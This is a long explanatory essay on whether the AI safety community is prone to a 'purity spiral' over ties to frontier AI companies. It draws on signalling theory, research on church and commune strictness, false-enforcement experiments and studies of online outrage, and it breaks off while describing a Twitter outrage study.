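# Purity spirals in AI safety communities and the costs of ever-stricter tests of commitment

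## What a purity spiral is, and why affiliations in AI safety are ambiguous

In a purity spiral, a group keeps demanding more commitment from its members because they gain by outdoing one another and lose by showing doubt. Writers have used the term for revolutionary governments, religious reformers and online hobby groups. The question here is whether it also fits the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders, policy groups, forums and activists who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Many members work for the frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), take money from them, or have friends there. Members disagree about whether such ties make AI safer or merely help the companies build it faster, so some may see disloyalty in work that others consider useful.

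### Where the term comes from

Gavin Haynes (2020), a journalist and former editor-at-large at Vice, popularized the term with a BBC Radio 4 documentary, *The Purity Spiral*, and an accompanying essay. He says a spiral occurs when a community becomes fixated on "a single value that has no upper limit, and no single agreed interpretation". Members can never show that they have enough of a value with no upper limit, and anyone can propose a stricter reading when nobody agrees on what the value requires. The result is outbidding, a competition for standing in which each member or faction takes a stricter position than its rivals.

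Haynes's longest example is about knitting. Nathan Taylor, a knitter on Instagram, started a hashtag to get people of different backgrounds talking, and it drew over 17,000 posts. Over the following months, participants came to consider more and more things racist. In January 2019 Karen Templer, a popular knitter from Nashville, wrote that her first trip to India would be like a flight to Mars, met with outrage, and apologised at length. Maria Tusken, a wool dyer in Seattle, then announced a break from Instagram because of what she saw as bullying, and other knitters denounced her for that. By this stage, Haynes writes, people could protect themselves only by openly offering support, not by staying out of the quarrel. When Taylor asked people to calm down, they turned on him too. He later posted a video giving his side, received well over a thousand messages of support, and within two weeks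 had made up in pattern sales what he had lost in cancelled work. Many knitters had apparently disagreed with the denunciations but kept quiet.

This account comes from one critic. Haynes approached more than 20 of the leading anti-racist knitters and none would speak to him, so his essay includes no defence from the people it criticises. His definition isn't established sociology either. Scholars have studied some parts of what he describes, such as why groups ask their members for sacrifices, but "purity spiral" remains a journalist's label for the whole. Haynes was not the first to use the phrase. In *Opposition, Imitation, and the Spread of Victimhood*, a chapter of their book *The Rise of Victimhood Culture*, the sociologists Manning and Campbell (2018) had already argued that competition over victim status can produce purity spirals, and that these limit what activists achieve.

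Others have since extended the label to much larger events. The Conversation's *History tells us that ideological purity spirals rarely end well* covers the English Puritans and the French Revolution. In one of its examples, Thomas Paine's tie to England made him suspect, and he spent almost a year in a French prison because the American ambassador, who hated him, would not vouch that he was no longer English. People pick such examples because they ended badly, and overlook groups that talked strictly for a few years and then relaxed, so the famous cases don't show how often strict talk turns into a spiral.

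### Boundaries, strictness and spirals

In a purity spiral, competition among members keeps raising what a group demands of them. People who complain of a purity spiral often mean something milder. A research charity that refuses to hire anyone who currently works on making AI models more capable has a boundary, because some conduct excludes people. If it also refuses anyone who has ever drawn a salary from an AI company or owns shares in one, the boundary is stricter, meaning that people must give up or refuse more to be accepted. But a strict boundary can stay fixed, as when a monastic order asks for poverty, chastity and obedience for centuries and adds nothing. For the charity to be in a spiral, its demands would have to keep rising because staff gained standing among themselves by proposing the next exclusion and lost it by asking whether the last one was wise.

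Complaints from inside the AI safety community tend not to distinguish strict standards from a purity spiral, in which members compete to be stricter. *Hot take*, a forum post, calls the movement "overly purist" and describes a set of sects, each maintaining its own level of purity. Its examples are the departures of safety-minded staff from OpenAI on several occasions, a suggestion to blacklist whoever decided to give OpenAI $30 million, and advice against publishing AI research. The post argues that all of these did or will do more harm than good, but grants that they were legitimate responses to a perceived increase in risk. The examples show people setting limits, some of them strict, but not whether competition among members made any of those limits stricter.

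Three signs would point to a spiral rather than to a boundary or to plain strictness:

1. The threshold rises over time, so that conduct the group accepted a few years ago now counts against a member.
2. Members punish people for associating with offenders, or for failing to condemn them, and not only for the offence.
3. Moderates leave or fall silent.

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A threshold may rise because the facts have changed. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he was fairly well insulated from the commercial side, and that this would probably be different now. The same article dates a clampdown on what company researchers could publish to around 2022. A critic who approved of a job at OpenAI in 2018 and objects to one today may have the same standards as before. Punishing association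 can also be ordinary prudence, as when a funder bars a grantmaker from judging a spouse's application. People may go quiet because they are busy or bored. The signs are therefore strongest as evidence of a purity spiral when they appear together and when members visibly gain standing by raising the demand.

### The community and its money

The AI safety community grew up largely online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute some 25 years ago, wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible in the late 1990s but later came to fear it. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that people there took human-level AI seriously well before the mainstream did. An offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people who have earned significant trust from existing members, and working on the subject professionally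 is not enough.

The other main source is effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. It first focused on global poverty, but by 2019 its leading thinkers regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. Much of the argument about company ties takes place on the movement's EA Forum. EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), so nobody has the authority to settle what it requires of its members.

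Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research and the rest on policy, governance and advocacy. That count misses many academics who do similar work under other names. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, do research outside the AI companies, while campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI press for a halt to development. A growing number of people with no ties to effective altruism are joining. But in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, a critical study from outside, Ahmed (2023) observes that they still have to pass through institutions that the older circles shaped.

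Most AI safety funding comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million.

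Several AI companies came out of the same circles. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been on the same 1990s mailing list as Yudkowsky. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in DeepMind within weeks. According to Justen, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI so that Hassabis could not create a dictatorship with AI. In 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Each new company had a safety argument behind it but also added a competitor to the race.

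Members disagree about what to make of this. Justen describes two camps, one around Yudkowsky and one around Coefficient Giving, with "open wounds" between them. Many in Yudkowsky's camp see Anthropic as one more company building a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one, while many in the other camp see it as the cautious competitor that might prevent disaster. The division goes beyond Anthropic. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Outsiders can miss the split. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide from Texas Public Radio, lists Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist alongside Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, though Justen puts them in opposing camps.

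The AI safety community looks susceptible to a purity spiral as Haynes describes it. Avoiding catastrophe is a value with no obvious upper limit, and its adherents disagree about what it demands. Haynes also thought that spirals take hold in places large enough to have stars but small enough for one group to rule, and a field of about a thousand people with one dominant funder is roughly that size. However, that funder views Anthropic favorably, which makes it an unlikely driver of a purity spiral against company ties. Even if the community is susceptible, that doesn't show that a spiral has happened.

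### Ties that people can read two ways

An ambiguous affiliation is a tie that observers can read as serving either safety or its opponents. Such ties are so common in AI safety that even the people who describe the community have them. Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Justen works, and is the main funder of Transformer, and both disclose the funding.

The most disputed tie is a job at an AI company, such as that of a researcher at Anthropic who studies how to keep AI models under human control. Her defenders argue, in Justen's summary, that only a frontier company can do or apply the research that advanced systems will need, set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Her critics reply that her work makes the product more useful, or that it amounts to safetywashing, the use of safety work or language to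 make a company look more responsible than it is. The essay *What just happened?* goes further and argues that safety researchers did so much to advance the technology over the past decade that the distinction between safety work and work that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning.

Ordinary engineering jobs at the same companies seem easier to judge. In *Agrippa's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Agrippa asked why people who do such work keep their standing among effective altruists, when by the movement's own standards it is about the worst thing they could do. The complaint is angry, but if Agrippa described the norm correctly, the community excluded hardly anyone, and its threshold for acceptance started low.

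Company funding raises similar doubts about organisations. Suppose a charity that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour accepts a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the foundation's AI safety giving at nothing in 2025 and perhaps $250 million in 2026, with an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, in charge of the relevant team. The grant might pay for tests that embarrass OpenAI, or it might discourage the charity from running them. Less direct links are harder to avoid. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, and his stake, worth more than $500 million, reportedly went into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls his foundation a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that it expects to channel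 much of the new AI wealth into charity. The technology site TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on what the AI companies are worth. A charity could stay pure by refusing all such money, but it might not be able to replace it, because Transformer notes that federal funding agencies have little interest in this research.

People can't undo their ties to a former employer. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. That experience helps them test models well, but it also means they are judging the work of old colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Some people will trust him more because he worked there, though a strict enough critic could ask why he ever joined.

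Conflict-of-interest rules handle friendships and marriages worse than any other kind of affiliation. A policy researcher in Berkeley may share a house with an engineer at OpenAI, and Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at a frontier AI company. At the top of the field, these ties are public knowledge. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and joined the company in January 2025. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that members of the community handle such connections in good faith, though the interviewees belong to that community themselves.

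The last case is a refusal to sign or condemn, which is ambiguous in a different way because the observer has only an absence to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Someone who didn't sign might have thought the danger was exaggerated or worried about how their employer would react. They might also have agreed with Yudkowsky, who wrote in *TIME* that a pause was not enough and that the whole enterprise should be shut down. It is even harder to interpret a colleague who says nothing when others denounce a friend's job at Anthropic. The silence could reflect approval, loyalty, a wish to stay on good terms with the company, or a lack of interest in the quarrel.

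## Why groups ask for costly proof of commitment

A group that offers money, jobs, status or trust attracts people who want those things and care little about the goal. It is hard to tell what a person wants from the fact that they work at Anthropic or did not sign an open letter. Groups that need to know whom they can trust often look for better evidence by asking people to give something up, which outsiders may mistake for zeal.

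Imagine a small charity that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It pays badly and few people have heard of it, so nearly everyone who applies cares about the work. Then a large donor starts funding it. Salaries go up, officials start asking the staff for advice, and two years at the charity now look good on the CV of someone who wants to work for a frontier AI company. That applicant may be able and pleasant, but he may also skip the tedious tests, soften a finding that would annoy a future employer, and leave as soon as a better offer comes. His managers will struggle to notice, because the charity exists to prevent disasters, and a year without a disaster looks the same whether he was careful or careless.

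In economics, a free rider is someone who enjoys what a group provides without contributing a fair share. AI safety now has enough money to attract free riders, although we can't tell from the amount how many have come.

### When a sacrifice sorts people

The charity could ask applicants whether they worry about AI, but all of them would say yes. A costly signal works better. It is an act that shows commitment because it would cost an uncommitted person more than a committed one. Suppose a group demands a signal of size *s*, and membership brings a benefit *B* to anyone who gets in. The signal sorts people correctly when

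cost of *s* to the committed < *B* < cost of *s* to the uncommitted

If the first inequality fails, committed people stay away, and if the second fails, uncommitted people join.

Suppose the charity asks new staff to promise not to work for a frontier AI company for a set number of years after they leave. As an illustration, let membership be worth 6 units to everyone. Each year of the promise reduces that value by 1 for a committed person, who had little wish for such a job, and by 3 for an uncommitted person, who applied because he wanted one. At two years, the uncommitted person has nothing to gain or lose by joining, and any longer promise keeps him out. The committed person will accept any promise shorter than six years.

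The charity has no reason to ask for much more than two years. If it asks for two and a half, the committed recruit comes out 3.5 ahead. If it asks for five, she comes out only 1 ahead, and the extra sacrifice is wasted because it keeps out no one else.

Suppose the field gains money and prestige, so that *B* doubles to 12. An uncommitted applicant will now make the old promise of two and a half years, because he loses 7.5 by making it and gains 12. To keep him out, the charity must ask for more than four years. Its threshold has risen, which is the first of the three signs of a purity spiral, yet nobody has become more zealous or tried to outdo a colleague. To show that a spiral is under way, a critic would have to show that demands rose by more than the growth in money and prestige can explain.

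The calculation also shows that a small sacrifice can be a good signal if it is much harder for uncommitted people than for committed ones. If each year of the promise reduced the uncommitted applicant's payoff by 1.2 instead of 3, then with *B* at 6 the charity would have to ask for more than five years, and its committed staff would lose most of what they gained by joining. The difficulty of a sacrifice can also depend on things other than commitment. Turning down a high salary is easier for someone with savings, so a group that admires people for doing so may partly be selecting for wealth.

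Anthropologists have used similar reasoning about religious ritual. Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, built on William Irons's idea that rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment. (The Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and share their property.) Sosis's graphical model indicates how costly a ritual must be to keep free riders from joining. It also suggests why religious groups may ask for private rituals. Observers can't use an unseen ritual to judge someone's commitment, but it may strengthen the conviction of the person who performs it.

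### Strict churches and free riders

Most research on costly demands concerns churches. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the large liberal and moderate Protestant denominations in the United States were losing members while conservative ones grew. Dean Kelley, a researcher with the National Council of Churches, proposed that the conservative churches did well because they were strict, and that strict churches were better at giving members a sense of meaning. This annoyed many people, because the usual assumption was that modern churchgoers would prefer tolerance.

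The economist Laurence Iannaccone, in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), treats religion as a club good, something that members produce together and only members enjoy. Each person's experience depends on how much the others put in. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, and a sick member gets more visitors in a congregation where people visit. Half-hearted members therefore lower the value of the church for everyone else, and the church can't easily measure fervour and expel those who lack it.

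A religious group can impose rules that are easy to monitor. Seventh-day Adventists avoid meat, Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and many Orthodox Jewish men wear side curls. In Iannaccone's account, such rules screen out people who would have joined only for the company and the help. They also make life outside the group more expensive or awkward, so members put more time into the group. For example, a man whose dress makes him stand out at parties will probably go to fewer of them. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) sums up the message to half-hearted members as "fish or cut bait", meaning commit or leave.

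Iannaccone's theory does not depend on religious faith. He models members as rational people who weigh costs and benefits, and he extends the model to fraternities, communes, political parties and work groups. In principle, it could also apply to a network of researchers and campaigners.

Kelley thought that the stricter a church was, the stronger it would be. But Iannaccone argued in a 1994 article that strictness has diminishing returns, and that each group has an optimal level that depends on its members. Beyond that level, the demands outweigh the benefits of belonging, and the group loses people it wanted to keep. In the charity example, every committed recruit drops out when the promise reaches six years. In real life, some would drop out sooner, because committed people differ. A committed researcher with a family to support, for whom each year of the promise costs 2, would drop out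 at three years.

Iannaccone and three co-authors later tested the idea in a laboratory and described the experiment in a plain account published by Oxford University Press (2013). Subjects received money they could keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied whatever went into the pot, so the group did best if everybody contributed, but each person did best by keeping the money and sharing what the others put in. Subjects could also choose which group to enter. In the "high sacrifice" groups, every dollar a player kept was worth only fifty-five cents.

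If a group destroys 45 percent of the money each member keeps, a player who plans to keep ten dollars loses $4.50 by joining, and one who plans to keep two loses 90 cents. The penalty is largest for those who plan to contribute least, as the signalling condition requires. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the players who joined had less reason to hold money back. Sacrifice can therefore raise cooperation even among strangers who share no creed. But the experiment's conditions favoured strict groups more than real life does, because no player could sincerely believe that keeping the money was the best way to help the group.

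### What happened to the communes

Communes provide a harder test because their members must share work to survive and can usually leave, and historians can often find out when a commune began and ended. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members and asked whether the more demanding communes lasted longer.

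Religious communes that made more costly demands of their members tended to survive longer, but among secular communes the number of demands had no clear relation to survival. The religious communes also imposed more than twice as many demands on average. These counts treat every rule as equally heavy, and survival could partly explain the number of rules, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add them. Even so, the difference between religious and secular communes is some evidence against the view that sacrifice binds a group whatever its beliefs.

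The sociologists of religion Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offered a possible reason why extra demands helped religious communes but not secular ones. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest or a quarrel doesn't show them that the commune has failed. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting one. They may also judge a rule by its results and resent it if it seems to do nothing. The AI safety community is secular and prides itself on argument, so it looks more like the communes that gained nothing from extra demands. A sceptic could answer that verifying that a catastrophe was averted is nearly as hard as verifying salvation.

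Later evidence weakens the case for strictness somewhat. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, checked which of 454 modern American communes listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Earlier research had found that religious communes were much more likely to last. In one sample of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. In the modern sample the gap was much smaller, with 86% of religious and 78% of secular communes surviving the five years. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other factors, chiefly a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land.

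Bader and colleagues also had rough measures of what communes demanded of members. Communes that charged a fee to join survived slightly more often than those that didn't (88% against 83%), and communes that required members to share their income survived at about the same rate as the rest. Neither difference was significant, with or without the controls. These findings don't overturn the older result, because five years is a short follow-up, missing data cut the main analysis to 233 communes, and the researchers left out 96 that they couldn't trace, many of which had probably folded. A joining fee is also a much smaller sacrifice than celibacy. Still, the study suggests that practical factors such as owning the land can affect a group's survival more than its rules do.

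### Whether strict churches grow

Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001) challenge Kelley's claim about growth more directly in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*. Using survey data on Americans born between 1903 and 1973, they found that women in conservative denominations had more children and had them earlier, which alone explained 76% of the shift from mainline to conservative churches. Conversions in that direction had not increased, so they did not contribute to the shift. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004), a review of the dispute, describes the three sociologists as wanting to get Kelley's thesis "off the table once and for all".

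Strictness could still explain a little of the growth that Hout and colleagues studied. Fewer people were moving from conservative churches to mainline ones than before, and strict churches may have become better at keeping their members, though the figures don't show that strictness was the cause. Growth is also only a by-product in Iannaccone's theory, which is mainly about how much members contribute. A church could have devoted members because it is strict and still be growing because they have large families.

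The fertility objection matters for AI safety because a professional field has to recruit adults rather than raise its own members from birth. Conversions are therefore the relevant measure, and strict churches were winning no more converts from the mainline than they had before. That gives little reason to hope that tougher standards will draw more people into the field.

Thomas and Olson (2010), in *Testing the Strictness Thesis and Competing Theories of Congregational Growth*, reported that stricter congregations grew more even after allowing for fertility. Tamney, Johnson and colleagues (2003), in *Strictness and Congregational Growth in Middletown*, found that the relation depended on social class. In their study of 98 churches in one American city, strict rules were associated with more growth in working-class congregations but less growth in middle-class ones.

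The Faith Communities Today survey of 2000, in which clergy and other local informants described more than 9,000 Protestant congregations, provides similar evidence. Conservative congregations that heavily emphasized abstaining from alcohol had 73% higher odds of growing than conservative congregations that did not. Among moderate congregations the figure was 55%, and among liberal ones the emphasis made no difference. Preaching against sex before marriage was associated with growth in all three groups, so liberal Protestants don't reject every rule. But they generally don't think drinking is wrong, and a church that insists on abstinence is asking them to make a sacrifice they don't value. These are correlations, and other work on the same survey found only limited support for the idea that strict churches grow faster. They fit Iannaccone's view that the best level of strictness depends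 on the members, and suggest that it also depends on what the group is strict about.

### Commitment or agreement on strategy

A liberal Protestant who leaves a church because it preaches against wine may be as devout as those who stay. She disagrees with them about what devotion requires. People in AI safety can likewise be equally committed but disagree about working at AI companies.

To see what this does to the charity's test, add a third applicant to the example. She is as committed as the first, but believes that she could do her most useful work at a frontier company. Refusing such work costs her 4 a year, because she gives up the job and also, as she sees it, a chance to make AI safer. If membership is worth 6, the three applicants respond like this:

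| Length of promise | Committed (1 a year) | Uncommitted (3 a year) | Committed, favours company work (4 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| 1¾ years | Joins | Joins | Stays out |
| 2½ years | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |
| 5 years | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |

No length of promise admits both committed applicants and keeps out the uncommitted one. The third applicant, though committed, drops out when the required promise reaches a year and a half, while the careerist stays until it reaches two years. Between those lengths, the charity would take him and lose her. A larger *B* doesn't help. When it doubles to 12, she drops out at three years and he at four.

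The charity wanted to measure commitment, but its promise also measures agreement on strategy. After a few years of hiring this way, its staff would largely agree that safety people should stay out of the companies. They might take that agreement as evidence that they were right, even though the promise had kept out most people who would have argued with them.

Some groups have good reason to test whether people agree with their strategy. An organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development can fairly turn down an applicant who thinks a halt would be a mistake, however sincere she is. Such a test becomes a problem when the group describes those who fail it as uncommitted.

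Stricter groups can reply that the careerist has every reason to say company work makes AI safer, since it excuses the job he wanted anyway. A charity that hears this from two applicants may be unable to tell which of them means it, and might turn both away and accept the loss. How good that decision is depends on how many of the people who say this are sincere, how much the charity needs them, and whether it could ask for a different sacrifice. If both applicants took the company job, the charity could ask them to live on a charity worker's salary and give away the rest. The sincere applicant would find this about as hard as any other committed person would, and the careerist would find it a good deal harder.

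## How the demand for commitment rises

In the charity example, the promise to stay out of AI companies had to get longer only when money and prestige made membership more valuable. But demands can also rise when nothing outside the group has changed. Members may try to outdo one another's commitment. Some may try to appear sincere by punishing others for breaking a rule that they themselves privately doubt (false enforcement). Readers may reward angry posts with likes. Moderates may leave, which makes the remaining members stricter on average even though nobody has changed their mind (selective exit). Researchers have mostly studied these mechanisms one at a time, using students, paid online volunteers, Twitter users and simulated people. None of the studies below looked at an AI safety group.

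### Outbidding and the standing of punishers

Outbidding can start when people gain standing by comparison with each other and nobody can observe commitment directly. Suppose a researcher in Berkeley turns down a job at OpenAI and her colleagues admire her for it. After three more people have done the same, turning down the job no longer makes anyone stand out. The next person who wants to be noticed must either give up something bigger or criticise those who have given up less. Criticism is usually easier, so it matters a good deal whether people respect the critic for it.

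Punishing others can signal trustworthiness, according to Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. They wanted to know why people accept a loss to punish someone who has done them no harm. In their model, a "signaller" can punish a selfish stranger, and a "chooser" then decides whether to take the signaller as a partner. Some signallers do best by cooperating when a partner trusts them and others do best by cheating, but the chooser can't see which kind she is dealing with. Punishing is sometimes a small burden and sometimes a large one, but it is more often small for trustworthy signallers, partly because they attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

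If signallers punish only when it is cheap, the chooser gains by accepting a punisher when

chance that punishing is cheap for a trustworthy person ÷ chance that it is cheap for an exploitative one > *c*/*b*

Here *b* is what a chooser can expect to gain from trustworthy partners, and *c* what she can expect to lose to exploitative ones, each weighted by how common they are. Suppose *c* is twice *b*. If 60% of trustworthy people and 20% of exploitative ones would lose little by punishing, the ratio of those shares is 3, which is more than *c*/*b*, so a punisher deserves trust. If nearly everyone would lose little by punishing, the ratio is close to 1 and the chooser learns almost nothing from seeing someone punish. Almost anybody can attack Anthropic in an anonymous post at little risk, so readers learn more from the same post under the name of someone who hopes to work in the industry.

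Jordan and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first stage, the signaller saw someone keep money instead of sharing it and could pay to punish that person. In the second, the chooser decided how much money to entrust to the signaller. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the signaller decided how much to give back. Among 397 pairs, choosers sent 16 percentage points more to signallers who had punished than to those who hadn't, and the punishers returned 8 percentage points more. Punishers were thus somewhat more trustworthy, which is a reason not to assume that the loudest critics of company jobs are frauds.

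In another 393 pairs, the signaller could also share money himself. The proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%. Choosers now sent punishers only 4 points more than non-punishers, and punishers no longer returned more. By contrast, choosers sent 37 points more to signallers who had shared, and those signallers returned 22 points more.

A better signal can therefore remove much of the reward for punishing others. If colleagues can see that a researcher runs the tedious tests and publishes findings that embarrass a funder, they learn little more about her from her opinion of somebody else's employer. In a group whose members know each other mainly through posts, denunciation may be one of the few signals available. This extrapolates from strangers playing for small sums, but it suggests that making good work more visible could reduce denunciation without requiring people to become kinder.

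The experiment didn't include outbidding, because each signaller faced a yes-or-no choice and couldn't punish more harshly than the last person had. To explain a rising demand, we also have to assume that a gesture loses value as more people make it, which is plausible but which Jordan and colleagues did not test. Even then, outbidding should stop when the next step would require people to give up more than the added standing is worth to them. Haynes's "no upper limit" describes the value that people compete over, not their savings or patience, which are limited.

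### Enforcing a norm one doubts

Some people who punish rule-breakers do not believe in the rule themselves. A person who has gone along with a group against her own judgement may worry that others can tell. Her compliance may not reassure sincere believers, who want people to comply for the right reasons. One way for her to look like a believer is to criticise those who break the rule, as believers do.

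Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tried to produce this behaviour in the laboratory. They invited 52 students to a wine tasting and gave each three cups. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine mixed with vinegar. Each student saw ratings from four other tasters, who were simulated by computer. All four praised A and rated B much lower, mostly even lower than the wine with vinegar. After the student gave a rating, a fifth simulated taster contradicted the others by rating A and B the same. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them in public and half in private.

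Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 conformed by rating B below A. When they graded the other tasters in private, they gave the dissenter better marks than the tasters they had agreed with. When they graded in public, they gave the dissenter worse marks. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter in both cases. The conformists' public grades therefore seem to have been partly for show. Some of the 27 may have sincerely rated B lower, though, because another 11 students rated B above A despite the pressure, and random variation in taste presumably worked in both directions.

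A second study, of 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately nonsensical academic text by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the experimenters attributed to a distinguished Harvard professor. On a scale where a B is worth 3 and a C is worth 2, students who graded the text in private gave it 1.56 on average. Those who graded it in public, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who had gone along with the praise marked the lone critic down in public, but in private they gave him about the same marks as everyone else.

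In a small pilot by Willer and colleagues, 18 students refused to agree when the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it. People seem to need some doubt about their own judgement before they give in to such mild pressure. That condition is easy to meet in AI safety, where there is plenty of doubt about whether a safety job at Anthropic does good or harm. The students were strangers and had nothing to lose by giving a bad grade. Members of a close professional group have more to gain by looking sincere, but they also risk retaliation and lost friendships.

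#### Whether observers are fooled

False enforcement is useful only if other people think it is sincere. In their third study, Willer and colleagues told 45 students about a man who had praised the nonsense text in a group discussion. Half learned that he had then given the text's critic a low mark for competence, and half that he had marked everyone equally. The first group guessed his private opinion of the text at 7.73 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.31 in the second group.

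Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, replicated this result but found that it depends on whether anyone asked the enforcer for his opinion. They gave 509 Americans a story about six college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. Five students publicly opposed a ban, and an accident exposed the sixth as a supporter. One of the five then turned out to have supported a ban in a private questionnaire. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely it was that a particular student had done so.

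When the organiser asked this student to assess the others and he dismissed the exposed student's view, readers rated him 4.62. When he called all the views equally valid, they rated him 6.74, so refusing to condemn made him look guilty. When he attacked the exposed student without being asked, they rated him 6.02, compared with 3.83 for the students who kept quiet. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan explain that a bystander can always claim not to have noticed an offence or seen why it mattered, so people wonder why someone would go out of his way to condemn it. The researchers expect such suspicion only where hidden dissenters have reason to fear exposure.

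On a forum, nobody has to comment on a colleague's new job at OpenAI. Someone who attacks it unprompted may look sincere, or may look as if he is hiding his own application to work there. But if others publicly ask him whether he condemns the job, he can no longer safely stay silent. Asking people to take a stand may therefore spread false enforcement more than volunteering criticism does.

#### How a few believers can move a crowd

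Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor’s Dilemma*, used a computer model to find out whether false enforcement could spread through a population that mostly opposes a norm. They placed 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the basic case, five are true believers, who always obey the norm and press others to obey when they see too many breaking it. The other 995 are sceptics, who start by ignoring it. Each sceptic has a conviction *S* between 0 and 0.38 and follows two rules:

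obey the norm if (share of neighbours pressing for it − share pressing against it) > *S*

also press others to obey it if that difference > *S* + 0.125

The extra 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing the norm. A sceptic with three believers among her eight neighbours, and nobody pressing the other way, faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. She will start enforcing the norm if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of sceptics. She then puts pressure on neighbours who may never have met a believer, and some of them give in too. When the five believers live next to one another, the norm usually spreads across the whole grid. The believers can eventually stop enforcing it because the sceptics enforce it for them. Adding five equally stubborn opponents of the norm made no difference.

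The cascade failed when Centola and colleagues scattered the five believers at random, because no sceptic had enough of them nearby. It also failed when everyone could see everyone else, because each sceptic knew how few people supported the norm. Randomly rewiring ties to link distant parts of the grid changed little up to about 1% of ties, but above 10% there were no cascades. In the model, false enforcement depends on people mistaking their own neighbourhood for the whole population.

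A shared house or a single office in Berkeley is more like one of these neighbourhoods than an open forum is. A forum offers less protection if a large minority sincerely supports the norm, because true believers who make up about a third of the simulated population can start a cascade even when everyone can see everyone else. Many people in Yudkowsky's camp do sincerely object to working at Anthropic. A forum also shows only what people are willing to say in public, so an anonymous survey would be a better check on whether the strict position has as much support as it seems to.

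Centola and colleagues also found that the norm could fail, oddly, when sceptics were converted to it. In one version of their model, sceptics who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, who then felt freer to disobey. In the run that the researchers describe, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. A group can therefore become less harsh because more of its members are sincere. The researchers present the model as a thought experiment about one kind of social pressure and don't claim that real groups follow its rules.

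### Likes and shares

Outbidding and false enforcement both need an audience. Social media provides a large one and counts its likes and shares. When an angry post gets more of these than its author is used to, the author may learn to write another angry one, even without any plan to gain standing.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this effect in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame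 or a wish to punish. They then tested whether users who received more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more of it the next, after allowing for how often they tweeted, their number of followers and their outrage over the past week.

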